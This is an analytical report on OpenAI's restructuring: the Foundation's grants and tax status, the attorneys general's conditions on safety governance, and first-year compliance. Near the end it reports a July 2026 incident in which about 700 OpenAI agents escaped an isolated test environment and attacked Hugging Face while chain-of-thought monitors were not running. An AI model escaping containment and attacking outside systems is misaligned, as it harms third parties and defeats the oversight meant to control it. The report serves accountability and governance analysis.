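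The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organisations in 2025. That was more than five times its grants for 2024, but only 0.025% of its year-end assets. The comparison with assets is a little unfair, since the Foundation held its stock for only the last two months of the year. It started with $14 million, so at least $27 million for the grants must have come from somewhere else, unless the Foundation had not yet paid all of them by December.

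Nearly all of that money came from a single programme. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (March 2026) reported that a $50 million initiative for community organisations had led to $40.5 million in grants to 208 nonprofits in 2025. The business press had therefore published the main figure for 2025 eight months before the return appeared.

The Foundation's promises are much larger. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health and "AI resilience", its term for helping society cope with AI, but set no date for spending the money. On 24 March 2026 Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, announced that the Foundation would invest at least $1 billion during the year in areas including life sciences, the effect of AI on jobs, and mental health, especially children's. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, was to lead the resilience programme.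 Jacob Trefethen, who came from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, was to lead the work on diseases.

According to 凤凰网, by early December 2026 the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and had paid out several hundred million. Whether it has kept the pledge depends on whether approved grants count as money spent. WTOP News described the pledge as $1 billion to "grant out" over the next year, which could mean either approving the grants or paying them. The return for 2026 should show how much went to whom, but it may not be due until November 2027.

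Even if the Foundation gave away $1 billion a year, that would be 0.6% of its end-2025 assets, and it would need 25 years to spend the $25 billion. It could raise $1 billion by selling about 0.7% of its equity in OpenAI.

### Public charity or private foundation?

A private foundation generally has to distribute about 5% of its investment assets each year. For the OpenAI Foundation, 5% of $167 billion would be $8.35 billion, about 200 times what it gave in 2025. At that rate, it would spend its $25 billion commitment in three years. This is one reason its tax classification has attracted attention.

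The law treats every 501(c)(3) organisation as a private foundation unless it fits one of several exceptions. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, Ellen Aprill, a senior scholar in residence at UCLA's law school, concludes that the OpenAI Foundation still qualifies as a public charity, although some commentators speculated that it no longer did after the restructuring. She also considers what reclassification would mean for the foundation and raises concerns about some of the current rules for both public charities and private foundations.

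In its 2024 return, OpenAI relied on a public support test, which compares a charity's public support with its total support over five years and sets a threshold of one third. OpenAI reported $7.7 million in gifts and $1.2 million in investment income from 2020 to 2024, which made public support 86.75% of the total. The calculation leaves out the value of the assets a charity holds and any gain from selling them, so a stake worth $140 billion does not affect the result while the charity keeps it.

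Income from the stake would lower the public share of the Foundation's support, however. Suppose the Foundation sold $1 billion of stock and earned 4% interest on the cash for a year before granting it. The $40 million in interest would count as support, but not as public support. If gifts stayed at their 2020–2024 level, the public share would fall to about 16%. The Foundation could still qualify with a share above 10%, but it would have to show from other facts that it operated as a publicly supported charity. Dividends from OpenAI Group would have the same effect. A large gift from the company would not help much, because a gift from a single private donor counts as public support only up to 2% of total support. One bad year would not change the classification, because a charity that passes the test keeps its status for the following year too.

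If OpenAI's nonprofit were a private foundation, it would file Form 990-PF, which would give the public more information. The form lists grants that the foundation has approved but not yet paid, so outsiders could compare a pledge with the grants approved to fulfill it. Private foundations must also disclose the names of their larger donors, which public charities can withhold.

The rules on dealings with insiders would be much stricter for a private foundation. A public charity can do business with its directors at a fair price, but section 4941 of the tax code bars most sales, loans and leases between a private foundation and its insiders, even on fair terms. The ban can extend to companies the foundation controls. A contract between OpenAI Group and a supplier largely owned by one of the directors might barely appear on Form 990, but under these rules it could be unlawful at any price.

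People who favour reclassification can argue that the Foundation resembles the organisations these rules were written for. Its wealth comes from one company rather than from public donations, it gives most of its money away as grants, and the same small group runs both the charity and the business. Its present classification doesn't require it to spend any particular share of its assets. The public support test also produces an odd result, because it is based on less than $8 million in gifts and excludes $167 billion in assets.

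But if the OpenAI Foundation became a private foundation, it might have to give up control of OpenAI Group, which the attorneys general had insisted it keep. Section 4943 generally limits a private foundation and its insiders to 20% of a company's voting stock, usually measured by the power to elect directors. The Foundation owns 26% of the equity but can appoint the whole board, so it would probably be far over the limit.

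The law makes an exception that might help the Foundation. It covers a business whose activities are substantially related to the foundation's charitable purpose, beyond raising money for it. OpenAI has always maintained that developing AI is how it carries out its mission. If the IRS accepted that argument, the Foundation could keep control, and its stock in OpenAI Group would no longer count in the 5% calculation. Reclassification would then bring stricter rules on insiders and more disclosure, but the required payout could be close to nothing. If the IRS rejected the argument, the Foundation would have to distribute billions of dollars a year and would probably lose control of the company.

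## The attorneys general's review of OpenAI's restructuring

After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, OpenAI dropped its first restructuring plan, which would have ended the charity's control of the business. The attorneys general reviewed the restructuring for more than a year and then let it proceed on written conditions. Several of these conditions concern the safety of OpenAI's models, a subject Form 990 does not cover.

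### Powers over charities

Attorneys general supervise charities because the public that charities serve is too large and loosely defined to do it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Delaware seldom intervenes in a corporation's basic structure. Mat Marshall, a spokesperson for Attorney General Kathy Jennings, says such cases usually concern the business activities of nonprofit hospitals (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, 2025).

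California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities under the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act. According to the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed, he has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, ensuring that charities comply with their articles of incorporation, and protecting their assets. The Act also covers charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California.

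A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations relied on these powers in their *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025). They cited a 1967 California case, *Lynch v. Spilman*, for the rule that everything a charitable corporation owns is dedicated to its charitable purposes. They also argued that Bonta had jurisdiction because OpenAI built up its assets in California and had little contact with Delaware.

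Courts usually apply the law of the state of incorporation to a corporation's internal affairs, so OpenAI could have contested California's authority. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI declined to argue the point, saying it was cooperating with both offices. Under the later memorandum, Delaware law defines the directors' duties, and a San Francisco court hears disputes about the agreement.

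The two attorneys general have power over OpenAI's business because a charity directs it, and neither has comparable powers over a PBC that no charity controls. Under OpenAI's first plan, the charity would have been a minority shareholder. The attorneys general could have asked whether it looked after its shares properly, but not whether the company released its models safely. *An Open Letter* from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that former OpenAI employee Page Hedley helped organise, warned both offices that the plan would undermine their ability to protect the public.

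### From October 2024 to October 2025

Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to restructure. Bonta's inquiry in California may be older. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (28 October 2025), he said his office had been investigating for a year and a half, which would put the start around April 2024.

OpenAI published its first restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. A public benefit corporation would run the business, and the charity would hire its own staff for projects in health care, education and science. Three days later, Delaware Attorney General Jennings filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Law360's *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move* (2025) reported that she disclosed her investigation in the brief. The investigation had been running for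 almost twelve weeks.

Jennings assigned Owen Lefkon, the state's fraud and consumer protection director, to the talks with OpenAI. She also hired the law firm Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman and the financial adviser Moelis & Company.

The petition reached Bonta on 9 April 2025. It asked him to sue to stop the restructuring, establish the full value of the charity's assets and move them to one or more independent nonprofits. Musk and his co-plaintiff, Shivon Zilis, had separately asked to be relators, private persons whom the attorney general allows to sue in the state's name. Bonta's office refused in a decision served on 14 April, and OpenAI's lawyers filed the decision in court the next day with the company's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Tong reported in *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that the office did not see how Musk's action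 served the state's public interest.

According to OpenAI, the same decision left questions about the charity's federal tax exemption to the IRS. This was also relevant to the petition because one of its two main allegations was that OpenAI had violated the terms of that exemption.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control of the business. Jennings's office says the decision followed "engagement and prompting" from her and Bonta. OpenAI told Bonta that its board had decided after consulting civic leaders and the offices of both attorneys general. By both accounts the attorneys general had some influence, but the accounts differ on how much.

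Later that month, Not For Private Gain pointed out that the revised plan did not guarantee the mission would come first. The operating agreement of OpenAI's existing business put the mission above profit, but directors of an ordinary PBC would only have to balance the two, even if the charity appointed them. The final terms required directors to put the mission first on safety and security, but not on other matters.

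In September 2025 the attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides and murderous delusions. The newsletter Obsolete quotes their warning that OpenAI's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely and that their offices would enforce this requirement. They were using charity law, which normally concerns money and property, to make demands about a product. On 27 October, the day of the California memorandum, OpenAI announced changes to how ChatGPT responds to users in a mental health crisis.

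OpenAI gave formal notice of the restructuring on 10 and 13 October. Sam Altman wrote in a post that he told Bonta around that time that OpenAI would not threaten to leave California if the state sued. Obsolete contrasts this with an earlier Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving. Bonta's office signed the memorandum 17 days after the first notice. Jennings issued her Statement of No Objection on 28 October, and the deal closed that day.

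Musk's lead lawyer, Marc Toberoff, called the result a "hastily arranged deal" in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). The formal notice period was short, but both offices had been studying the restructuring for at least a year, and nearly six months had passed since OpenAI changed its plan.

### Control through Class N stock

The California memorandum has 28 numbered paragraphs. The first 21 mostly contain OpenAI's commitments, and the rest set out the agreement's legal effect.

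The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N common stock. Under paragraph 2 of the memorandum, as long as the Foundation holds this stock, its board has the sole power to appoint the Group's directors. It can also remove them, but the memorandum does not call this power "sole". Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) attributes this difference to the Group's certificate of incorporation, under which a two-thirds vote of the shareholders can also remove directors. However, the other shareholders cannot remove more than a third of the Group's board in any twelve months.

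This is a remote threat for now. If each share carries one vote, the Foundation has 26% of the votes and other shareholders have 74%. Removing a director whom the Foundation wanted to keep would take about nine-tenths of those other votes, which is impossible without Microsoft's 27%. Even then, the Foundation would choose the replacement. Removal would become easier if the company issued new shares that reduced the Foundation's percentage.

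Paragraph 7 lists the decisions for which the Group needs the Foundation's written approval. They include changing the mission or the corporate governance guidelines, selling material assets, issuing more Class N stock, and creating most other kinds of stock that can vote for directors. The Group also needs approval for changes to its certificate or bylaws that would particularly harm the Class N holder. Budgets, ordinary contracts and the choice of chief executive are not on the list, so the Foundation can act on them only by replacing directors.

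Paragraph 2 also leaves it to the Foundation's board to decide whether to give up the Class N stock. Doing so would end the Foundation's power of appointment and its approval rights. It would probably count as a change of control, which requires advance notice to Bonta but not his consent.

Paragraphs 3 and 4 require the Group to have the same mission as the charity and to publish the OpenAI Charter of 2018. In the Charter, OpenAI promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does, it will stop competing with that project and help it. A lawyer in Jennings's office told the Financial Times that the Charter was one of the key concessions. Not For Private Gain welcomed it but pointed out that the promise would bind the company only if it were in the Group's certificate of incorporation, which it is not.

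### Safety decisions

A PBC's directors usually balance stockholders' financial interests with other interests. On safety and security issues, however, Paragraph 8 requires OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission and ignore stockholders' financial interests. The Group's certificate of incorporation also contains this rule.

The rule's reach depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. The memorandum doesn't define the term, except to include everything the Safety and Security Committee does. Releasing a model with a known dangerous capability would clearly qualify, and setting the price of a subscription would not. Lobbying against a safety law is harder to place. Not For Private Gain calls it regrettable that the rule does not explicitly cover lobbying, because commercial interests could conflict with the mission there too. The directors, who meet in private, would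 have to classify each decision themselves before applying the rule.

Under paragraph 9, the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the Group. Its powers come from a written consent that the charity's board adopted on 15 September 2024. The memorandum quotes one clause of it, on reviewing safety practices in "model development and deployment". The Foundation and the Group must also sign a contract giving the committee an "effective approval right" over the Group's safety and security actions, in line with the practice before the restructuring, which the memorandum does not describe. OpenAI must promptly send Bonta the contract and any material amendments.

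Paragraph 11 confirms that the committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. This matters because management could otherwise answer the committee by showing that the model had passed the company's tests. The committee is not required to use this power. The Foundation must tell Bonta in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but it does not have to tell him when the committee blocks a release or decides not to.

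Under paragraph 10, the committee's chair may not sit on the Group's board but can attend all its board and committee meetings. He receives the information the Group's directors regularly get, and anything else they are shown about safety and security. The paragraph does not entitle him to more than the directors have, so if managers kept a worrying test result from them, it would not require managers to show it to him.

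The committee may also need staff. The outside directors worked an estimated five hours a week in 2024, which left little time to supervise a company with thousands of employees. Paragraph 13 partly addresses this by requiring the Group to give the Foundation, free of charge, the employees, research, models and other support it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

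Paragraph 12 is much vaguer. OpenAI will "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others, but the paragraph sets no standard for judging whether those measures are adequate.

### Reports, meetings and notice

Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires OpenAI Group to publish reports at least once a year that demonstrate progress toward its mission. This goes beyond the biennial statement to stockholders that Delaware requires. But the memorandum does not specify the reports' contents or a publication date, and nobody independent has to check them, so a report that described only successes could satisfy the wording.

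Bonta's office gets its own information through the meetings in paragraph 18. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year, and senior people from the Group must be available every quarter, or more often if necessary. OpenAI will help set the agenda and provide timely information about its operations. The Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release, does not have to attend, so Bonta's office would have to ask to hear from its members.

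Paragraph 19 requires 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to any of four changes: a change of control of the Group, a new mission in its charter, a weakening of the Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. Under paragraph 20, the 21 days do not start until OpenAI has supplied all the material facts, and Bonta may hire experts to study the change at the Foundation's expense. He cannot veto a change, so if he objected and OpenAI went ahead, he would have to go to court.

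The headquarters clause is weaker than Bonta's announcement suggested. He said he had secured a commitment that OpenAI would "remain right here in California". OpenAI agrees in paragraph 1 to keep its headquarters there, but subject to the directors' duties and the Foundation board's ability to advance the mission. Paragraph 19 provides for notice of a move, so the parties evidently thought one was possible.

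### What happens if OpenAI breaks the agreement

In paragraph 22, Bonta agrees not to object to the restructuring, relying on what OpenAI told him, including that the deal was "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the charity. His agreement also depends on OpenAI having left out no material facts. In paragraph 28, he says he is unaware of any facts that contradict OpenAI's account and reserves all his rights.

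These clauses mean that Bonta's signature is not an independent finding that OpenAI's information was correct. They also protect him, because if it later emerged that OpenAI had withheld something important, he could argue that he was no longer bound by his promise not to object. By then, though, investors would have held the new shares for some time, and a court might be reluctant to undo the deal.

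Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court under paragraph 24. The memorandum has no expiry date, and paragraph 27 allows termination only if both sides consent in writing. OpenAI therefore cannot end it alone, but a future attorney general could agree to end it without consulting the public. Under paragraph 23, the memorandum does not affect other litigation, including Musk's lawsuit.

The table sorts the main terms by who is guaranteed to learn what. Bonta's office could ask for more information at its meetings with OpenAI or through an investigation.

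| Term (paragraph) | The public | The attorney general alone | Nobody outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class N control (2, 7) | The Group's certificate of incorporation | Advance notice of changes to the main rights | Most other approvals that the Foundation gives or refuses |
| Mission-only rule (8) | The rule | Nothing specific | How directors apply it |
| Safety and Security Committee (9–11) | An outline of its powers | Its contract with the Group, and notice of changes to its authority | Its decisions and reasons |
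| Free support for the Foundation (13) | The Group's obligation | Nothing specific | What the Foundation requests and receives |
| Independent directors (15) | The requirement for a majority | Nothing specific | The board's reasons for calling a director independent |
| Progress reports (17) | At least one a year | Nothing further | The material OpenAI leaves out |
| Meetings (18) | Nothing | What OpenAI tells the office | Anything the office does not ask about or OpenAI does not offer |
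| Major changes (19, 20) | Charter amendments, after filing | 21 days' notice and the material facts | Plans that have not yet reached the notice stage |
| Disputes (24) | Court filings, unless sealed | Earlier correspondence | OpenAI's internal discussions |

The public can therefore read most of the rules but gets only one regular report on how OpenAI applies them. The decisions that matter most for safety are in the last column.

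### Delaware's Statement of No Objection

Delaware's terms are close to California's. Not For Private Gain compares the two documents paragraph by paragraph and quotes Delaware's version of the mission-only rule, which is almost identical to paragraph 8 of the California memorandum. It reports that Delaware also requires annual public reports, regular meetings and 21 days' notice of major changes, and lets the attorney general hire experts at OpenAI's expense.

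The two states' approaches differ mainly in form. The California memorandum is an agreement that both sides signed, with its own rules on disputes and termination. Delaware's attorney general declared that she had no objection, provided OpenAI kept its commitments. Both offices kept the right to go to court, according to Obsolete.

The promise about headquarters seems to have no Delaware counterpart, since Delaware's paragraph 1 corresponds to California's paragraph 2. This smaller difference would make sense, because Delaware had no reason to bargain for jobs in San Francisco.

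Jennings described her aims in more detail in her announcement than Bonta did in his. She wanted the safety mission to take priority over the PBC's financial interests, and she wanted the charity to keep control and be treated fairly, both financially and in its access to OpenAI's technology. Her announcement lists eight commitments but omits the annual public reports, the only term that guarantees the public regular information.

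### What stayed confidential

Outsiders can check the attorneys general's terms but not much of the evidence behind them. The published documents leave out:

- the documents and information OpenAI gave the two offices, which the California memorandum relies on but does not list;
- Moelis's analysis, which Jennings's announcement mentions without giving a figure or conclusion;
- the basis for OpenAI's assurance that the deal was financially fair to the charity;
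- the September 2024 consent that defines the Safety and Security Committee's powers, apart from the clause quoted in the memorandum;
- the number of shares the Foundation could receive under its warrant, and the details of the old profit caps;
- the figures in the independent valuation that OpenAI obtained in 2019, when the charity moved assets into the for-profit business.

Some of this secrecy is normal. Companies would share less with a regulator if they expected everything to appear in the press, and a public valuation could hurt OpenAI in negotiations with investors. OpenAI has less reason to keep the committee's powers secret. A document stating when a charity's directors can stop a model's release has little obvious commercial value, and Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish it.

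### Overlapping boards

Critics objected most often that the same people would run both the charity and the business it is supposed to control. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, a member of the Eyes On OpenAI coalition, told CalMatters there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest here". Stanford law professor Robert Bartlett says in CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* that he expects the deal to give the safety committee a "pretty active role", but he thinks the committee's effect will depend on its members and their relationship to OpenAI. Steven Adler, who used to lead a product safety team at OpenAI, wants the committee to be more independent.

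Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the charity's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

A right to replace OpenAI Group's directors might not give the charity control in practice. The charity's board had the legal right to dismiss Altman as chief executive in November 2023, but its decision was reversed within days, and the two sides dispute the reason. The petitioners said that people with a financial interest in OpenAI got the decision reversed, which proved that the charity could not use its power. OpenAI replied that virtually all its employees had supported Altman, denied that they did so for money, and said that the charity had emerged stronger, with five new independent directors and better policies on conflicts of interest.

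The attorneys general responded to the overlap between the boards with modest safeguards. They required the safety committee's chair and, within a year, a second director to stay off the Group's board. They also required directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on their separate duties, partly from the Group's chief compliance officer. Todor Markov, another former OpenAI employee, told Obsolete that the directors' legal duty to the mission reduces the problem, because the attorneys general can enforce it. OpenAI did not answer CalMatters' questions about further safeguards.

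Paragraph 15 also requires a majority of the Group's directors to be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgement. The Group's board decides who meets that standard, and it judged that seven of the eight directors at closing did, all except Altman. Obsolete questions three of the seven, Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo, because they run businesses that buy from OpenAI or could profit from its success. If those three did not count as independent, only four of the eight directors would, one short of a majority. The attorneys general could have avoided this dispute by writing a test that did not rely on the board's opinion.

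### No stated penalty

The California memorandum sets no fine for a breach and no automatic consequence, such as removing a director. If OpenAI published an empty annual report or ignored a notice deadline, Bonta would have to persuade a judge to act.

The attorneys general say they are willing to sue. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI", and Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". They can now enforce the specific terms as well as use their ordinary powers against directors who neglect the charity's mission. Not For Private Gain reads the terms as allowing them to intervene if the safety committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons.

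A court order would be a stronger remedy than a small fixed fine, which a company of this size could treat as a routine expense. The lack of a penalty therefore matters less than the lack of information, because an attorney general who never learns that the committee discussed a dangerous model cannot ask a judge to review its decision.

### The price paid to the charity

OpenAI's critics disagreed about what the charity should have received. The petitioners wanted the charity's assets to go to an independent organisation, following the example of Blue Cross of California. That health insurer began as a nonprofit, moved assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Not For Private Gain put more weight on the charity's control of OpenAI. An independent foundation with ordinary shares would have avoided the overlap between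 the boards, but would have had no power to halt a release.

OpenAI rejected the comparison with Blue Cross. It argued that the charity was not converting to a for-profit company or selling control, and that the earlier cases relied on California statutes about health facilities. It also said that the charity had received fair value for the assets it transferred in 2019. On this view, Bonta had no reason to order a new valuation.

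Control matters to the price because buyers usually pay extra for it. Obsolete reports that Zvi Mowshowitz put the value of control alone at 20% to 40% of the company. The charity should have been paid if it gave up control, but no payment was due if it kept control, as OpenAI insists it did. The final terms leave the charity with partial control. It used to control the management of the business, and now it appoints directors and has a say over safety and a short list of major changes.

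Musk's offer of $97.4 billion for the charity in February 2025 raised the same issue. In January, the press had reported a stake of about $30 billion for the charity, less than a third of his offer. OpenAI called the bid a pretext to disrupt its fundraising and said it was irrelevant because control was not for sale.

The charity's final stake was much larger, at 26% of OpenAI. The $30 billion represented between 9% and 19%, depending on the valuation. Some of the increase came from the company's rising value, but the percentage grew too. The attorneys general may have pushed it up, though neither has claimed so in their announcements. Others thought even a large stake was the wrong remedy. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* urged them to reject a version in which the stake was worth $100 billion, arguing that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit corporation since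 at least November 2023.

The hardest part of the valuation is the old profit cap. Before the restructuring, the charity reportedly owned about 2% of the business, in addition to its right to profits above the cap. The exchange looks very different depending on how successful OpenAI becomes:

- If OpenAI were worth $500 billion and investors had not reached their caps, the old 2% would be worth about $10 billion. The new 26% is worth $130 billion.
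- If OpenAI reached $5 trillion, the new stake would be worth $1.3 trillion before any dilution. The warrant could add hundreds of billions, according to a source who spoke to The Information. The value of the old rights would depend on the undisclosed caps.
- Obsolete uses estimates by the economist Anton Korinek to imagine OpenAI worth $30.9 trillion. Most of that would have gone to the charity under the old arrangement. The new stake would be worth about $8 trillion, plus the warrant.

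The charity therefore does better than under the old arrangement unless the outcome is extraordinary, in which case it does worse. Whether the trade was fair depends on how likely an extraordinary outcome is and where the caps began to apply. OpenAI's founders designed the old arrangement specifically for an extraordinary outcome, so critics have reason to give that loss a lot of weight. Altman argues that the caps made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AI, but not when there are several strong competitors.

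OpenAI also told Bonta that many investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of its unusual structure, and that the money it did raise was conditional on changing that structure. A smaller share of a well-funded company could be worth more to the charity than a larger claim on one that fell behind. Luigi Zingales, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, doubted that the caps were the obstacle, since they allowed returns of up to 100 times the investment. Obsolete adds that investors had little reason to fight for the caps' removal unless they thought their returns might one day reach them. Both points weaken OpenAI's argument about the caps, but investors may still have disliked the old structure's complexity.

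Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant's tenfold condition could lead the charity to favour speed over caution. The people deciding whether to halt a risky model would also be responsible for a charity that could lose a large sum if the model were delayed. Paragraph 8 requires them to ignore stockholders' financial interests, but the charity could argue that more money would help it pursue its mission.

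The attorneys general have not explained how they judged the price. Jennings made fair financial treatment one of her three aims and hired Moelis to analyse the price. Bonta relied on OpenAI's assurance that the deal was fair or reasonable. Both may have had good grounds, but nobody outside the negotiations can test their conclusion without knowing the profit caps, the terms of the warrant or Moelis's figures.

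## The first year under the agreements with California and Delaware

The agreements that let OpenAI restructure turned one year old in late October 2026. In early September, Not For Private Gain (2026) had compared 20 of OpenAI's commitments with the public record. The campaign rated OpenAI "compliant" on five and "presumed compliant" on eight more, which generally meant no sign of a breach had become public. It called three "potentially noncompliant", one partially met and one uncertain. It left the other two open because OpenAI still had time to appoint a second Foundation-only director and publish its first annual report.

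Not For Private Gain criticised the restructuring from the start, so its five favourable ratings are fairly convincing. The eight presumptions are much less informative. The table updates the evidence to December 2026 where something has changed, and also shows whether an outsider could detect a breach.

| Commitment (paragraph of the California memorandum) | Public evidence | Could an outsider detect a breach? |
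|---|---|---|
| Headquarters in California (1) | OpenAI remains in San Francisco | Yes |
| Foundation's control through Class N stock (2) | The Foundation still holds the stock | Yes |
| Same mission for both organisations (3) | No announced change | Yes |
| Publishing the OpenAI Charter (4) | The Charter is still on OpenAI's website | Yes |
| Foundation directors' duties, and charitable assets in California (5, 6) | None either way | No |
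| Foundation's approval of major changes (7) | No sign of a change that needed approval | Only if the change became public |
| Mission-only rule for safety decisions (8) | The rule is in the Group's certificate | No |
| Safety and Security Committee's approval right (9) | The committee exists, but its contract is secret | No |
| Committee chair's access to Group meetings (10) | Zico Kolter was still chair in September | No |
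| Committee's power to halt releases (11) | Kolter's testimony about two requests for delay | No |
| Reducing risks to teenagers and others (12) | New protections, and lawsuits alleging that they are inadequate | Partly, as the memorandum sets no standard |
| Free support for the Foundation (13) | The support agreement is secret | No |
| Second Foundation-only director (14) | Paul Christiano joined on 9 September 2026 | Yes |
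| Independent majority on the Group's board (15) | The board applies its own test | Partly |
| Conflict policies and three independent committees (16) | No public confirmation that the committees exist | No |
| Annual public report (17) | No report known | Yes |
| Regular meetings with the attorney general (18) | None | No |
| 21 days' notice of major changes (19) | No known change that required notice | Only if the change became public |
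| Annual training for directors on both boards (21) | None | No |

An outsider could confidently detect a breach of only six of the 20 commitments. Most of those six cover formalities, such as the location of an office or the text of a web page. Almost all the commitments about how OpenAI handles dangerous models are in the "No" rows.

### The second director and the overlapping boards

OpenAI met the requirement for a second Foundation-only director when Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board seven weeks before the deadline. The Foundation then had 11 directors, nine of whom were also directors of the Group. The other two, Christiano and Kolter, can ask awkward questions and record a dissent, but they cannot outvote the nine.

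OpenAI had already added David Vélez, who runs Nubank, and Robin Vince, who runs BNY, to both boards in July. Nubank and BNY are financial companies and large enough customers that OpenAI features them on its website. According to Not For Private Gain, six of the ten Foundation directors before Christiano's arrival had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. All six also sat on the Group's nine-member board. If none of them counted as independent, the Group would have three independent directors out of nine, compared with four out of eight by a similar test when the restructuring closed.

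Some of these ties are more worrying than others. A bank that buys OpenAI's software would probably find another supplier if a release were delayed. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, also runs Sierra, a company that builds its chatbots on OpenAI's models, so he has more at stake in OpenAI's product schedule. OpenAI has not explained how the Group's board decides which relationships compromise a director's independence.

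The Foundation's legal control has stayed the same, although its share of the stock has probably shrunk. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22.3%, worth roughly $190 billion. Removing a Group director against the Foundation's wishes would then require about 86% of the other stockholders' votes, down from 90%.

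A stock market listing could change more. OpenAI's finance chief has told employees that the company will be public in 2027 or sooner, and Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the safety committee's contractual rights will remain in force after a listing. Going public might also give outsiders more information, since a company selling shares to the public normally has to describe its voting arrangements and publicly file its important contracts.

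### The annual report on the mission

Paragraph 17 requires an annual report from OpenAI Group on its mission. The company had not published one by early September 2026 and appears not to have done so by early December, more than 13 months after the restructuring.

OpenAI may dispute that it is late. The memorandum sets no publication date, so the company could argue that a report published by the end of 2026 would count as its first-year report. It could also point to its narrower publications, including a technical report on the July cyberattack and a framework for disclosing safety incidents. But those documents cover individual events and procedures, so a reader could not use them to judge a year's progress toward the mission.

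Not For Private Gain proposed eight topics for the first report. It asks OpenAI to define "safety and security", which the memorandum leaves open. It also asks when the committee has delayed a release, what staff and money the committee receives, and how directors handle their duties to two organisations. Another topic is the Charter's promise to help a safety-conscious rival. OpenAI still publishes that promise but gives little indication of how it would carry it out. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to cover any of these topics.

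### The Safety and Security Committee in 2026

OpenAI has told the public nothing about the contract that is supposed to give the committee its approval right, not even whether it is in force. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the right extends, for example whether it covers only the release of models or also OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon.

The best evidence that the committee acts is Kolter's testimony in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that it had met no pushback. This is encouraging, but Kolter described requests, whereas the memorandum gives the committee power to impose a delay. The remarks that Not For Private Gain quotes do not name the models or give dates. The committee already existed in September 2024, so both requests could have come before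 the agreements.

The agreements faced their hardest test in July 2026, when about 700 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

OpenAI's staff had several earlier chances to intervene. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company patched it and resumed its cyber evaluations three days later. OpenAI has acknowledged that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that models write out as they work, did not run on these evaluations.

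Not For Private Gain cites the incident as a reason to doubt OpenAI's compliance with the mission-only rule. The incident is strong evidence of poor safety practice but weaker evidence of a breach. The rule applies to the Group's directors, and employees made the known decisions. If nobody told the directors about the server crash, they had no decision to make about it. Even if they knew, someone would have to show that they had considered stockholders' finances when they should have considered only the mission.

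The committee's own duty is broader, because it reviews OpenAI's safety "processes and practices" as well as individual releases. That duty covers the lack of monitoring on a dangerous evaluation, whether or not anyone reported the particular events. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee had asked about monitoring or heard of the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee the company's investigation of the incident, so the committee will partly be reviewing its own supervision.

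In August OpenAI paused work on its next major model, Astra, wherever security did not meet a new standard. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached the critical level for cyber capabilities, the highest in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for deciding when a model is safe to release. OpenAI had promised to update the framework before any model reached that level, but had not done so.

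OpenAI therefore had no written standards for a model like Astra, so the committee's judgement mattered more than usual. The public does not know whether the committee asked for the August pause or approved the restart.

Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) reports a second pause, which OpenAI described in an essay on 30 November. The company said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. That is some evidence that safety can outweigh commercial interests at OpenAI, but the article attributes the decision to the company and does not mention the committee.

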